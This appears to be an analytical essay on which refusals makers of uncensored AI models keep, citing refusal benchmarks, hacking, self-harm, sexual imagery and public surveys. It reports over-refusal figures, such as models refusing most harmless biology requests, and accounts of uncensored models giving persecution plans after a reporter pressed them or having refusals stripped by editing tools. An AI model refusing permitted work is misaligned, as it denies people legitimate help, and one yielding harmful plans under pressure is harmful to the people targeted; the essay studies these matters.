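The requests came in groups of three, and those in each group had the same task but different targets. In one group, the task was to design a protein that attaches to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. A separate set of 15 requests had an openly harmful aim, so any careful model should refuse them.

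The updated results page for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* lists nine models that refused at least 95% of the openly harmful requests but differed greatly on the rest.

| Model | Harmless targets refused | Borderline targets refused | High-risk targets refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 91% | 100% |
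| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 96% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 97% | 95% |

These figures support complaints about refusals. A biologist who found that Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, refused nine out of ten harmless requests would have an obvious reason to want an uncensored version. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.6 already refused every request about high-risk targets.

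But Grok 4.20 refused all the openly harmful requests and very few of the harmless ones, so a lab can block openly harmful requests without getting in the way of most biologists. A high refusal rate in the last column isn't clearly good, because those requests had a legitimate research purpose. A protein that attaches to a toxin, for example, might lead to an antidote.

Some refusals probably came from filters on the companies' services, which aren't included when someone downloads a model. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals had the same stock reason, which Weidener and colleagues interpret as a feature of the service rather than of the model's weights.

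Three models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3, each refused the openly harmful requests only once in 75 attempts. Someone who uncensors one of these models has hardly any biological refusals to remove. If the altered version answers questions about dangerous biology, that may reflect the original lab's choices more than those of the person who altered it.

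SecureBio makes finer distinctions in BioTIER, its test of 542 prompts. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) says SecureBio would restrict a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, open other risky topics to verified researchers and leave the rest of biology open to everyone. A model running on somebody's laptop can't verify a researcher, so its maker has to either open those other risky topics to everyone or block them for everyone. A maker who dislikes refusals could reasonably open them and block only the most dangerous set.

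### Hacking

Makers are more willing to allow hacking because defenders need much of the same help as attackers. A security tester has to find a weakness and show that someone could exploit it, and a program that shows this would also work in a real attack. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account, describes a month in which defenders used AI models to search nine government organisations for weaknesses. The models cost £13,000 to run and found critical weaknesses, all of which the organisations have fixed.

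Criminals can make requests that look exactly like a security tester's. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest ability who attacked at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude flagged nine requests and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Uren concludes that nobody can separate lawful from criminal hacking without knowing what the user intends, and that governments should focus on improving security rather than demanding stronger refusals.

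This is a good reason not to expect much from refusals, but it also means that a maker who allows hacking can't know how many criminals the model is helping. Recent attacks suggest that the number is growing. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated tools built for security testing with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to other models.

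The NCSC found that the tools were fast, thorough and cheap, but did not exploit new kinds of weakness or give the typical attacker new abilities. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The tools are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now.

The report is a reason to worry about open models, but it is weak evidence that blocks in uncensored ones would help. In Martin's account, the NCSC does not distinguish uncensored models from ordinary open ones, whose refusals Uren considers ineffective and easy to remove. Attackers who bought resold access may not have used open models at all. Even if every maker in the table blocked hacking, these attackers would have plenty of alternatives.

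Defenders are unlikely to benefit as much as attackers, at least for now. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) also warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. If an attacker's program crashes a stranger's server, the attacker can move on to the next one, but a hospital that crashed its own server would have a serious problem. A small business with no security staff would face faster attackers and get no benefit from an uncensored model.

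Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* raises the broader concern that AI can give people the ability to cause harm without the training that professionals receive. Doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to destroy bridges, but they rarely do, partly because their long training also teaches a code of ethics. But the essay predicts that refusals will fail in the long run, as small open models spread.

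A general block on hacking is harder to justify than a block on mass-casualty weapons because it would hinder many honest users, and because an organisation can fix a weakness in its software once somebody finds it. A narrower rule, such as refusing to write ransom notes, would hinder security testers less, but criminals can write the notes themselves.

### Suicide and self-harm

Nous Research rewards its models for refusing to help with suicide, while the early Dolphin model that 404 Media tested complied when the reporter insisted. The main reason to block such help is that the user may be the person in danger. Many suicidal crises are short, and public-health researchers have found that making a common method harder to reach can reduce the total number of suicide deaths.

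A refusal could help in a similar way. Somebody in a crisis may not look for another model, as a criminal will, and a delay of one evening can be enough for the worst of the crisis to pass. An easily removed block is therefore more useful here than against hackers.

Adults can have good reasons to talk about suicide, such as grieving a sister's suicide, caring for a suicidal friend or considering assisted dying in a country that permits it. A model that answers every mention of the subject with a refusal and a helpline number may make a lonely person feel more alone. One participant in the online dispute over Heretic argued that parents need to understand how people talk children into self-harm so that they can prevent it.

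Another participant accepted that companies should build protections into chatbots for the public, but objected to forcing them on people who run models at home. However, a person can install a model while well and turn to it months later in a crisis. A home model also can't distinguish the adult who installed it from a teenager in the same house.

A maker can meet most of these objections with a narrower block that refuses instructions and encouragement but allows conversation. A bereaved person doesn't need instructions, and a novelist needs a believable character much more often than a working method. A parent can learn the warning signs without a model writing a script for persuading a child. drowzeys comes close to this by forbidding content that promotes self-harm, although the rule appears only on the model's page.

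Role-play is the hardest case, because a user may be speaking through a character. Teknium and colleagues praise Hermes 4 for treating fictional prompts as fiction and staying in character without repeated disclaimers, and their trials included simulated users in distress. This behaviour is useful to novelists, but a model that stays in character may fail to detect that the user is the one in despair. Nous wants its model both to refuse suicide-related requests and to stay in character, and it has not explained which should take priority.

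### Sexual images of real people

A maker that allows suicide-related content can argue that adults are entitled to take risks with their own lives. That argument doesn't apply to fake nudes, because the person depicted hasn't consented.

Even if such an image is made for private use, it can leak from a stolen phone, and the person pictured can't stop its maker from sharing it after an argument. Someone who wants to allow these images could compare them to private fantasies, which hurt nobody if they stay private, but a fantasy carries neither risk. Making the image is already an offence in Britain, while American federal law covers only publishing it or threatening to.

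Satire is a better reason for an exception. Participants in the Heretic dispute complained that AI tools refuse crude sexual jokes about politicians. Cartoonists have drawn rulers in obscene situations for centuries, and voters should be able to mock the people who govern them. A satirist can usually mock them with a drawing that nobody would mistake for a photograph, so a maker could allow caricature and block realistic images.

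Such a block would also affect some people who do consent. An adult performer may want to generate sexual pictures of themselves, and a model can't distinguish the performer from a stalker with the same photographs. A paid service could require proof of identity and consent, but a downloaded model has no way to verify either. The block would inconvenience the performer, who has other ways to make the pictures, but without it the stalker's victim could lose a job or have to move house. Blocking realistic sexual images of identifiable people therefore seems clearly better when consent can't be checked.

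Written stories are harder to judge. Fans have long written sexual stories about celebrities, and readers rarely take them for reports of real events. A story about a classmate that is sent round a school is harassment, even if everyone knows it is invented. A maker could leave celebrity fiction alone and forbid harassment, but the model would often have to guess who the named person was.

### Fiction and drawings involving minors

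Makers and hosts agree most about blocking sexual images of real children and generated images that look real. They agree less about sexual content involving invented children in stories and drawings. GitHub's rule explicitly covers such content, and JanitorAI removes even characters whose age is unclear.

The objection to the broadest rules is that an invented character is not a victim. Venice's co-founder argues that no exchange with a machine has a victim. Broad rules can also stop a survivor from getting help with a memoir.

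Hosts have practical reasons for strict rules on fictional sexual material about children. They often can't tell whether a character is invented or is a real child under another name. A rule that depends on the character's stated age is easy to evade, and drawings often leave the age unclear, as AI Horde found when its filter misjudged anime. Abusers can also use stories and pictures to persuade a child that abuse is normal. Researchers have not settled whether fictional material makes its users more or less likely to abuse children, so neither side can base its argument on such an effect.

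The strict rule is better justified if it covers sexualised depictions of children but still allows abuse as a subject. A novel or memoir can show that an adult abused a child, and what happened to the child afterwards, without presenting the child sexually. Books such as *Lolita*, whose narrator sexualises a child while the novel exposes him, are difficult exceptions. But if an AI model declines to help with such a passage, the writer can still write it.

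### Hateful and political speech

Makers of uncensored models cite freeing political speech among their most frequent aims. Hartford wanted a model for each political and religious group, and Nous Research's Arete-27B, a retrained Alibaba model, repeats the Chinese state's account far less often than the original. The case for removing refusals is strongest here, because a refusal on a political question often reflects a company's or a government's opinion. Pan and Xu, cited by Weidener and colleagues, found that models from China refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese much more often than other models. Someone asking one of those models about the Tiananmen Square massacre has a good reason to want the refusals removed.

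Removing refusals doesn't produce a neutral model. 404 Media asked ChatGPT and two early models that Hartford had uncensored why some races had lower IQs than others. ChatGPT refused to answer, and Hartford's models contradicted each other. His version of WizardLM answered that the subject was controversial and that there was "some evidence", while his Dolphin model answered that scientific research did not support the claim.

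Those answers support both sides. Makers have a reason to block answers that lend weight to racist claims, because a fluent model may persuade people whom an angry forum post would not, and it can write a thousand versions of a claim in an afternoon. But Dolphin, an uncensored model, gave the most useful of the three answers because it corrected the mistake in the question, while ChatGPT told the user nothing. A refusal may even convince a suspicious person that the company is hiding something.

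The case for allowing answers is much weaker when a user wants help acting against people. 404 Media also asked Dolphin for a plan to round up all the Jews in the United States. Its first reply explained why the request was wrong, but after the reporter pressed further, a later reply suggested which government agencies would have to cooperate. A maker can let a model discuss any opinion and still have it refuse to plan persecution. drowzeys, VECTORVV1 and WhiteRabbitNeo all forbid harassment, which covers part of persecution, but none of their rules mentions action by a state.

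Makers would still disagree about which plans count as persecution. When 404 Media asked WizardLM the same question, it produced a plan to arrest undocumented immigrants at work, detain them and deport them. Many voters support that policy and governments have carried it out, but many other people consider it a serious abuse. A maker would have to choose between taking a side in an election issue by blocking the request and helping with what some users consider persecution by allowing it.

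## Why some prohibitions survive

Makers who disagree about whether to block hacking help and political speech mostly agree on blocking sexual content involving children, and a few also block help with suicide or human trafficking. They may think these things are wrong, fear prosecution or bad publicity, or yield to pressure from a hosting site or payment company. Some blocks may remain only because nobody managed to remove the refusals the original lab trained into the model.

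| If the cause is | Expect blocks that |
|---|---|
| Moral conviction | Cover what the maker thinks is worst, even where the law allows it |
| Legal exposure | Follow the criminal law, especially where possession alone is a crime |
| Pressure from hosts and payment companies | Appear after a supplier demands them |
| Reputation | Follow bad publicity and are easy for outsiders to see |
| Leftover training | Vary with the base model and removal tool, and that no maker announces |

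### Fear of the law

The law explains the block on child sexual abuse material well. Possessing such images is usually a crime, while Americans can generally possess instructions for malware legally. WhiteRabbitNeo and Abliteration fit this pattern, because both allow hacking but block sexual content involving children.

Legal risk should also matter more to services than to people who publish weights, because the service itself produces the image. AI Horde, Civitai, Latitude and JanitorAI all forbid sexual content involving minors, while only three of the ten model cards compared earlier do. Neither group is a random sample, and services can enforce such a rule more easily. But adding a sentence to a card takes little effort, so the difference probably depends partly on who expects to be prosecuted.

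Fear of legal action is a weaker explanation for the suicide exception that Teknium and colleagues made when testing Hermes 4. An American company is unlikely to be prosecuted over a suicide method described by a model it published, though a lawsuit is more plausible. In 2024 the mother of a Florida teenager who had killed himself sued Character.AI, which runs role-play chatbots. But someone injured by a home-made bomb could also sue, and Nous Research's exceptions do not include bombs.

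### Suppliers and publicity

Civitai is the clearest case of outside pressure, since it banned depictions of real people in the week it lost card payments. Outside pressure explains few of the other blocks. AI Horde is free, so no payment company could have demanded its filter, but its volunteers did not want to generate abuse images. Hugging Face's written policy covers malicious code and non-consensual sexual content, but most makers who publish there mention neither on their model cards.

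Large companies say openly that they care about their reputation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models behave, lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" as a goal. Among the makers and sellers of uncensored AI, WormGPT's seller came closest to admitting such a concern when he told a journalist how he wanted people to see his product. Civitai added filters to its image generator on the day a critical investigation appeared.

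Whether a maker announces a block is a poor test of whether it acted to protect its reputation, because that motive could explain either choice. A company seeking public approval would advertise its blocks, but Nous's customers dislike refusals, so it may have protected its reputation with them by not advertising its three exceptions. Timing is a better test, and nothing in the account by Teknium and colleagues suggests that a scandal prompted the exceptions.

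### What leftover training can explain

Leftover training explains the behaviour of altered models better than it explains their makers' rules. As this explanation predicts, the abliterated Gemma models differed widely in what they still refused, and some refusals concerned animal cruelty, which none of the ten model cards mentions.

Refusals left over from a model's original training can't explain the rules and filters that makers write themselves. They also seem a poor explanation for why makers agree on prohibiting child exploitation. The models that the security company Alice altered with Heretic answered nearly every request in a test that included child exploitation. If makers relied on whatever refusals survived this kind of editing, the prohibition would often disappear.

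### Counting deaths

Mass-casualty weapons would come first in a ranking of harms by the number of people they could kill. Of the ten makers and vendors compared earlier, only WhiteRabbitNeo comes close to banning them, with a rule against military use. The large companies do include such weapons in their lists. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety test from the industry group MLCommons, allows a model to give information about nerve gas or anthrax but not to "enable, encourage, or endorse" creating them.

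A maker could reply that probability matters too. More than 700,000 people kill themselves each year, while chemical and biological attacks have been rare. If an uncensored model gives a would-be poisoner little useful help but many people in despair talk to it, blocking help with suicide might save more lives than blocking help with such attacks. When Nous chose its exceptions in 2025, there was some evidence that models gave novices little help in a laboratory.

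Even this version of the argument doesn't explain why makers block sexual images of invented children, which kill nobody, or why Nous's list includes trafficking but apparently not terrorism. The makers seem to base their choices more on whether a use preys on vulnerable people than on how many people it might kill.

Moral conviction is the most plausible explanation for a prohibition when other explanations, such as legal risk or pressure from suppliers, are weak. For example, AI Horde's founder banned abuse images without being sure that the law required it. Nous's exceptions for trafficking and suicide are also good evidence of conviction, because the company had less legal reason to make them and no supplier is known to have demanded them.

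### What the blocked harms have in common

Shared features may explain which harms makers block more simply than motives do. Four features seem promising: an identifiable victim, a victim who can't consent, no lawful use, and an output that does harm as soon as it exists. The table shows which of them apply to each of seven kinds of request. The last column covers only the ten makers and vendors compared earlier.

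| Request | Identifiable victim | Victim can't consent | Lawful uses | Output is itself the harm | How the ten treat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of a real child | Yes | Yes | Almost none | Yes | Nine probably block it |
| Sexual image of an invented child | No | No real victim | Disputed | Disputed | General bans often cover it |
| Help with trafficking | Yes | Often | Almost none | No | Nous blocks it |
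| Encouraging suicide | Yes, the user | Disputed | Few | Sometimes | Four have some block |
| Fake nude of a real adult | Yes | Could, but hasn't | Few | Yes | Two block it |
| Mass-casualty weapon | Not in advance | Victims haven't consented | Few | No | One bans military use |
| Cruelty to an animal | Often | Yes | Few | No | None mentions it |

The idea of an identifiable victim is hard to apply to abuse material about invented children. The Internet Watch Foundation (2026), a charity that tracks abuse imagery, points out that people can train image models on photographs of real abuse, which harms the survivors again. An image may have real victims, then, even if the child in it does not exist. But this argument depends on the model's training data, and it doesn't cover written stories.

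The idea that makers protect those who can't consent doesn't fit animal cruelty well. Animals can't agree to mistreatment, yet the only known refusals on this subject are left over from the original models. Suicide is also hard to fit, because the user may say they have consented. A maker who blocks the request has to believe that a person in crisis can't meaningfully consent, or that the risk of being wrong is too great.

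The lack of a lawful use does not fully explain which prohibitions survive, because mass-casualty weapons have few lawful uses but are missing from most makers' lists. Whether a request has a lawful use also depends on how broadly one defines the request. Researchers sometimes need harmful material to test safeguards. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) reports that the makers of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, generated it with an uncensored model, Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored. Britain's proposed rules for testing models would make a narrow exception of this kind even for abuse imagery.

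Whether an output is harmful in itself does not explain which outputs makers block. If it did, they would treat fake nudes almost as strictly as sexual images of children, but Civitai long tolerated models of real people, and only VECTORVV1 names fake nudes on its model card. Nous wants help with trafficking refused, even though such help does no harm until somebody acts on it.

Sexual images of real children have all four features, which may be why makers agree about them more than about anything else. In Nous's three exceptions, the request also exposes a vulnerable person to harm from someone else, or from themselves in a crisis. This fifth feature fits the exceptions better than any of the four, but it was chosen after the exceptions were known. It also implies a block on defrauding confused elderly people. That isn't clearly among Nous's exceptions, although drowzeys and VECTORVV1 forbid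 it in general terms.

### What mainstream models refuse

For comparison, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how 16 mainstream models responded to 200 harmful requests in 14 categories. That count includes four models twice, once with reasoning and once without. An AI judge decided whether each response delivered what the user asked for. The models failed to comply with 95% of requests about violent crimes, 92% about sex-related crimes and 91% about suicide and self-harm, but only 47% of requests for specialized advice.

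These results partly match the choices made by the makers of uncensored models. Suicide ranks near the top for refusals, as it does for Nous, and models were least likely to refuse requests for advice that often has an ordinary use. But Nous's exceptions do not include violent crime in general, although harm to minors would presumably cover some violence against children.

Further down the ranking, child sexual exploitation came ninth, with an average refusal rate of about 77%, and indiscriminate weapons came tenth, with about 71%. Oddly, intellectual property ranked above both. Taken literally, this would mean that mainstream models refuse intellectual property requests more reliably than requests involving child sexual exploitation.

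The design of Li and colleagues' test makes that conclusion doubtful. Of the 25 requests about child exploitation, 17 came from real conversations with chatbots, and an automatic classifier had assigned the category. Some may have been ambiguous stories rather than clear requests for abuse material. The rates also exclude requests that a company's filter blocked before the model could answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 each had 19 such requests out of 200, and if these included the worst requests about children, the ones counted were milder.

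The weapons category had only ten requests. Claude Opus 4.6 refused half of those that the researchers counted, but in another test it refused every request about high-risk biological targets. Anthropic's filter may have stopped the clearest weapons requests, leaving the model to answer the vaguer ones. Li and colleagues were studying how models word their refusals, and their test is too small to rank harms precisely.

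They found that the model gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the request would cause, in 70% of refusals and cited its rules in only 6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 gave an ethical reason in 152 of 175 refusals and cited its rules in six, although the company openly lists legal and reputational protection among its goals. The reason a model gives is therefore poor evidence of why its maker wanted the refusal. This is also true when an uncensored model condemns a request in moral terms, since it may just be repeating wording it learned from the original lab.

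### Where the large companies' rules are vague

Large companies prohibit far more than the makers of uncensored models do. Von Recum and colleagues describe two lists for testing refusals, one with 45 categories and one with 66. These lists usually combine extreme harms with matters of taste or risk. Google DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot, for example, had rules against hate and harassment, but also against stereotypes and claiming to be human.

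The companies' policies are least precise on subjects where makers of uncensored models disagree. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) compared eight companies' rules on hate speech and disinformation for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression. They found that most were vague and did not clearly define what they were meant to protect.

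Each company's model also received 64 lawful but controversial prompts, 512 in all. Outright refusals had become rare, except from Alibaba's Qwen3, which refused systematically. xAI's Grok 4 got a perfect score for answering. Some models complied but added arguments against the position the user had asked for. Most models were more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post making the same case.

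These results support treating political speech as a contested harm. Companies have become more willing to answer, as the makers of uncensored models wanted, and their remaining differences seem to come from their own design choices or from Chinese censorship. The comparison can't show whether the companies agree about children or weapons, because all the prompts were lawful and the policy comparison covered only the two kinds of speech.

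### What the public wants AI to refuse

Surveys show broad support for prohibiting sexual images of children. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity, surveyed more than 2,500 people in the UK, and Nordot reports that about 88% thought AI-generated sexual images of under-18s should be illegal. About 40% did not know that such images were already illegal. At least 28% of the sample must therefore have supported a ban without knowing that one existed, so their support wasn't based on knowing the law.

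Other polls are less direct. In March 2026 the polling company Savanta surveyed 2,204 UK adults for the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), and 82% wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems were safe by design. Few people would oppose something described as safe, and the charity campaigns for such rules. Its *Strong public support for EU child sexual abuse legislation* also reports 88% support for a proposed EU law among more than 6,000 adults in Germany, Italy and Poland, but that law concerns online abuse material generally, so the result is weaker evidence about AI.

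The public also objects to fake nudes, though most makers of uncensored models do not mention them. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, and respondents generally considered deepfake pornography harmful. In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues asked 315 Americans to imagine deepfakes of themselves. Respondents strongly opposed the creation of such images and objected even more to sharing them, but some were more tolerant of people who only sought them out.

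The public is stricter than many makers on offensive speech. The think tank The Future of Free Speech (2025) surveyed people in 33 countries in October 2024. FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, by the think tank's director, Jacob Mchangama, reports that in every country fewer than half supported AI generating content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. No more than 38% in any country approved of political deepfakes. The think tank would have preferred the opposite result, so it is unlikely to have biased the survey toward this one.

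People seem to judge AI more harshly than one another. Mchangama told the journalist Angele Latham that most Americans would let a person insult the flag, but far fewer would allow the same insult in AI-generated content. That distinction conflicts with the view, common among makers, that a model is only a tool and its user should be as free as someone with a pencil.

Companies have an interest in finding that the public agrees with them. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. Their preferences matched the company's rules about 80% of the time, with most disagreement over political, sexual or graphic content and criticism of conspiracy theories. But OpenAI used one of its own models, already trained on human preferences, to judge which answers best fitted the rules. About a third of the participants lived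 in the United States, and all had to read English. The company also chose prompts on which reasonable people might differ, so the study can't show what nearly everyone rejects.

Public judgement depends on more than victims and consent. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (2025), Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI, from a romance with a robot to deciding criminal sentences. Each person rated 12 uses and ticked whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. Those five qualities predicted the average ratings very accurately. However, differences between the uses explained only about 37% of the variation in individual ratings, so people disagreed a good deal about the same use.

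### From agreement among makers to a wider consensus

The makers of uncensored models are a small group. Those who have published positions mostly write in English, use the same few websites and dislike being told what to do. Their agreement could reflect this shared culture. Some of it isn't independent, since VECTORVV1 copied its list from a model card that an AI agent may have written.

Still, a prohibition from someone hostile to refusals is better evidence of a consensus harm than the same prohibition from a large lab. Large labs block so many subjects that one more block is only weak evidence. Suppose one in ten of the subjects labs refuse is a consensus harm and the rest are contested. If a lab blocks 95% of consensus harms and 80% of contested ones, then knowing it blocks a subject raises the chance that the subject is a consensus harm from 10% to only about 12%.

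Suppose that a maker who dislikes refusals blocks 60% of consensus harms and only 5% of contested ones. Learning that this maker blocks a subject raises the chance that the subject is a consensus harm from 10% to 57%. If a second such maker independently blocks it too, that chance rises to 94%, but if the second copied the first, it stays at 57%. These rates are invented, and the real ones are unknown. The example shows why a few independent makers can be more informative than many labs, and why copied lists add almost nothing.

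Legal pressure weakens this argument for the most common block. A maker who thought fictional abuse images harmless might still prohibit them to avoid prison, in which case the block would not reflect a moral judgement. Nous's exception for suicide is better evidence of its makers' beliefs because the law had less to do with it, but far fewer makers share it, so it is weaker evidence about everyone else.

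The agreement about children extends to the rules of criminal markets, whose members otherwise have little in common with Nous or AI Horde. Criminals also have legal and commercial reasons for those rules, and some sellers don't follow them. DIG AI, for example, reportedly produces abuse material. People also agree less about borderline cases. When Japan banned possession of child pornography in 2014, it left out manga and anime, which GitHub's rules for AI projects would cover.

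Makers' lists are a poor guide to what other cultures would prohibit. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries, conducted for Google. In every country, more than 20% of respondents said that some aspects of their culture should never appear in generative AI, and religion and tradition were the main concerns. The exact shares are uncertain because some samples were unbalanced, with only 56 people from Cameroon and nobody over 34 from Nigeria.

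None of the ten makers and vendors lists religious offence as forbidden. In Indonesia, 68% of respondents put religion or tradition among the three identities most important to their culture. An Indonesian maker who disliked most refusals might still block blasphemy, though Hartford would probably think users should be free to remove that restriction.
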